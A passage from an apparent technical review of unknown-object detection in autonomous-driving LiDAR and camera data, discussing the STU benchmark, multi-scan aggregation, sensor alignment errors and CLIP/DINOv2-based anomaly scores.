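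The unknown objects also differ from those in STU. For SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, Liu and colleagues used all vehicle classes as the unknowns, removing their labels but leaving the vehicles in the training scans. CARLA-OOD has 245 simulated samples, with 34 unfamiliar objects placed in front of the car. None of these tests uses real LiDAR scans of objects that were absent from training. STU would be suitable for such a test because it has eight cameras as well as a LiDAR.

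Feature Mixing takes 0.013 seconds to make outliers for a map of 256 × 352 positions, compared with 4.81 seconds for NP-Mix, and it runs only during training. The camera network, which has to run in the car, adds more computation. The camera also contributes little in the dark, when a system that relies on it may face a new domain shift.

Fusing camera and LiDAR data may worsen errors at object borders. If the two sensors are misaligned by 0.2°, a LiDAR point gets the image features of a spot about six pixels away. That offset is 7 cm on an object 20 m away and 17 cm at 50 m, more than half the width of a 30 cm box. Nekrasov and colleagues had no exact reference for the positions of STU's cameras and checked the alignment by eye, which is the usual practice.

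### Using earlier scans

A car approaching an object scans it again every tenth of a second. Overlaying these scans, after correcting for the car's movement, gives the object more points. At 50 km/h and 1,024 measurements per turn, a single scan puts about 1.2 points on the 30 cm box at 44 m. The last five scans together put about 5.4 points on it, just above STU's five-point minimum. Successive scans can therefore help with small and distant objects, and they may hit a plank that lies between two rings in a single scan.

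The overlay has to be accurate, because an error of 0.1° in the car's direction shifts a point 50 m away by 9 cm, enough to blur a small object. Moving objects also smear. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m over five scans, and the resulting streak of points could be mistaken for an unknown object. Processing five times as many points also takes longer, and LIDO already takes 90 of the available 100 milliseconds for a single STU scan.

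A cheaper option is to run the detector on each scan and combine the results. Suppose it finds a real object in 60% of scans and reports a particular false object in 10%. If the errors in different scans are independent, requiring at least three detections in five scans gives

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

where q is the chance of a detection in one scan. The real object is accepted 68% of the time and the false one 0.9% of the time.

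In practice, errors are correlated across scans because the car's view changes little in half a second. A network that labels a chair "other vehicle" in one scan may do so in all five, and the same applies to a hedge that looks strange on a new street. Combining scans should therefore work best against brief errors, such as those caused by rain or by points that fall across an edge. It does not help with bins, which the detector would flag more consistently.

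Camera researchers have video datasets for this kind of work, including SOS, with 20 staged sequences, and CWL, with 26 simulated ones. STU is also suitable because it includes the car's estimated position for each scan and gives each unknown object the same number throughout a sequence. Researchers could use it to measure the distance at which a detector first finds an object, which matters more for braking than the detector's average score over all scans.

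Nekrasov and colleagues trained and tested on single scans, although the original Mask4Former can process several at once. LIDO, REL and NDP also score one scan at a time, and Li and colleagues leave features that combine space and time to future work. Their STU results therefore don't measure what earlier scans would add.

### Pretrained features and names for unknown objects

Networks pretrained on large image collections, such as DINOv2, learn from a much wider range of objects than a network with 19 classes, so they may keep the features that distinguish a sofa from a car. This could reduce confident wrong labels. It might also reduce errors in new places, because the pretraining images come from many settings.

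Vision-language models such as CLIP go further by comparing images with text. They turn a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers that point in similar directions if the two match. One possible OOD score compares a region's image features f with the names of the known classes and with a long list of other nouns:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{other}} e^{\cos(f,\,t_u)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{\cos(f,\,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{u \in \text{other}} e^{\cos(f,\,t_u)/\tau}}$$

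Here t is the list of numbers for a phrase and τ is a temperature. With τ at 0.01, an armchair with a similarity of 0.28 to "armchair", 0.22 to "road" and 0.20 to "car" scores 99.7%. If the closest noun on the list is "furniture", with a similarity of 0.25, the score is still 95%. NDP's extra logits for unknown content follow a related idea, and Li and colleagues cite work on vision-language models to support them.

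Naming objects would also help with clutter, because a planner could treat a bin, a plastic bag and a brick differently. But the names can be wrong, and the system would still need to respond cautiously to objects that match no phrase well.

There are two ways to bring such features to LiDAR. The simpler one gives each point the features of the matching image pixel, which requires a camera in the car that is exactly aligned with the LiDAR. The other is distillation, in which a LiDAR network learns to reproduce the image features during training and then works without the camera. Li and colleagues' review lists distillation among the techniques that can improve OOD detection in 3D. But a LiDAR network cannot recover a colour or a printed label that the sensor did not measure.

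Distant objects can be a problem for pretrained features too. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. At 50 m, the 30 cm box covers about 100 pixels of STU's narrow-angle camera image, or about half a patch, so its features would be mixed with those of the road. Enlarging that part of the image would help, but it would add computing time to a network that is already large.

Pretrained models have worked well on camera images, notably in Nayal and colleagues' UEM method. Mosco and colleagues note that camera researchers have begun using CLIP for anomaly segmentation, and that recent LiDAR work uses pretrained image models for ordinary segmentation.

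UEM reached an AP of 6.8% on STU's LiDAR scans, which contain real unknown objects. Li and colleagues used Mask4Former for all methods in that test, so UEM apparently ran without the DINOv2 features it was designed for. Its low AP is therefore not evidence that pretrained features lose their advantage on real unknown objects.

A proper test on STU would also have to account for what "unknown" means for a network pretrained on web images. Nekrasov and colleagues chose objects that do not appear in their driving data, but the network's pretraining images almost certainly included chairs, ladders and umbrellas. This is an advantage for road safety, but it means that a high benchmark score may reflect recognition of familiar objects rather than an ability to detect unfamiliar ones.
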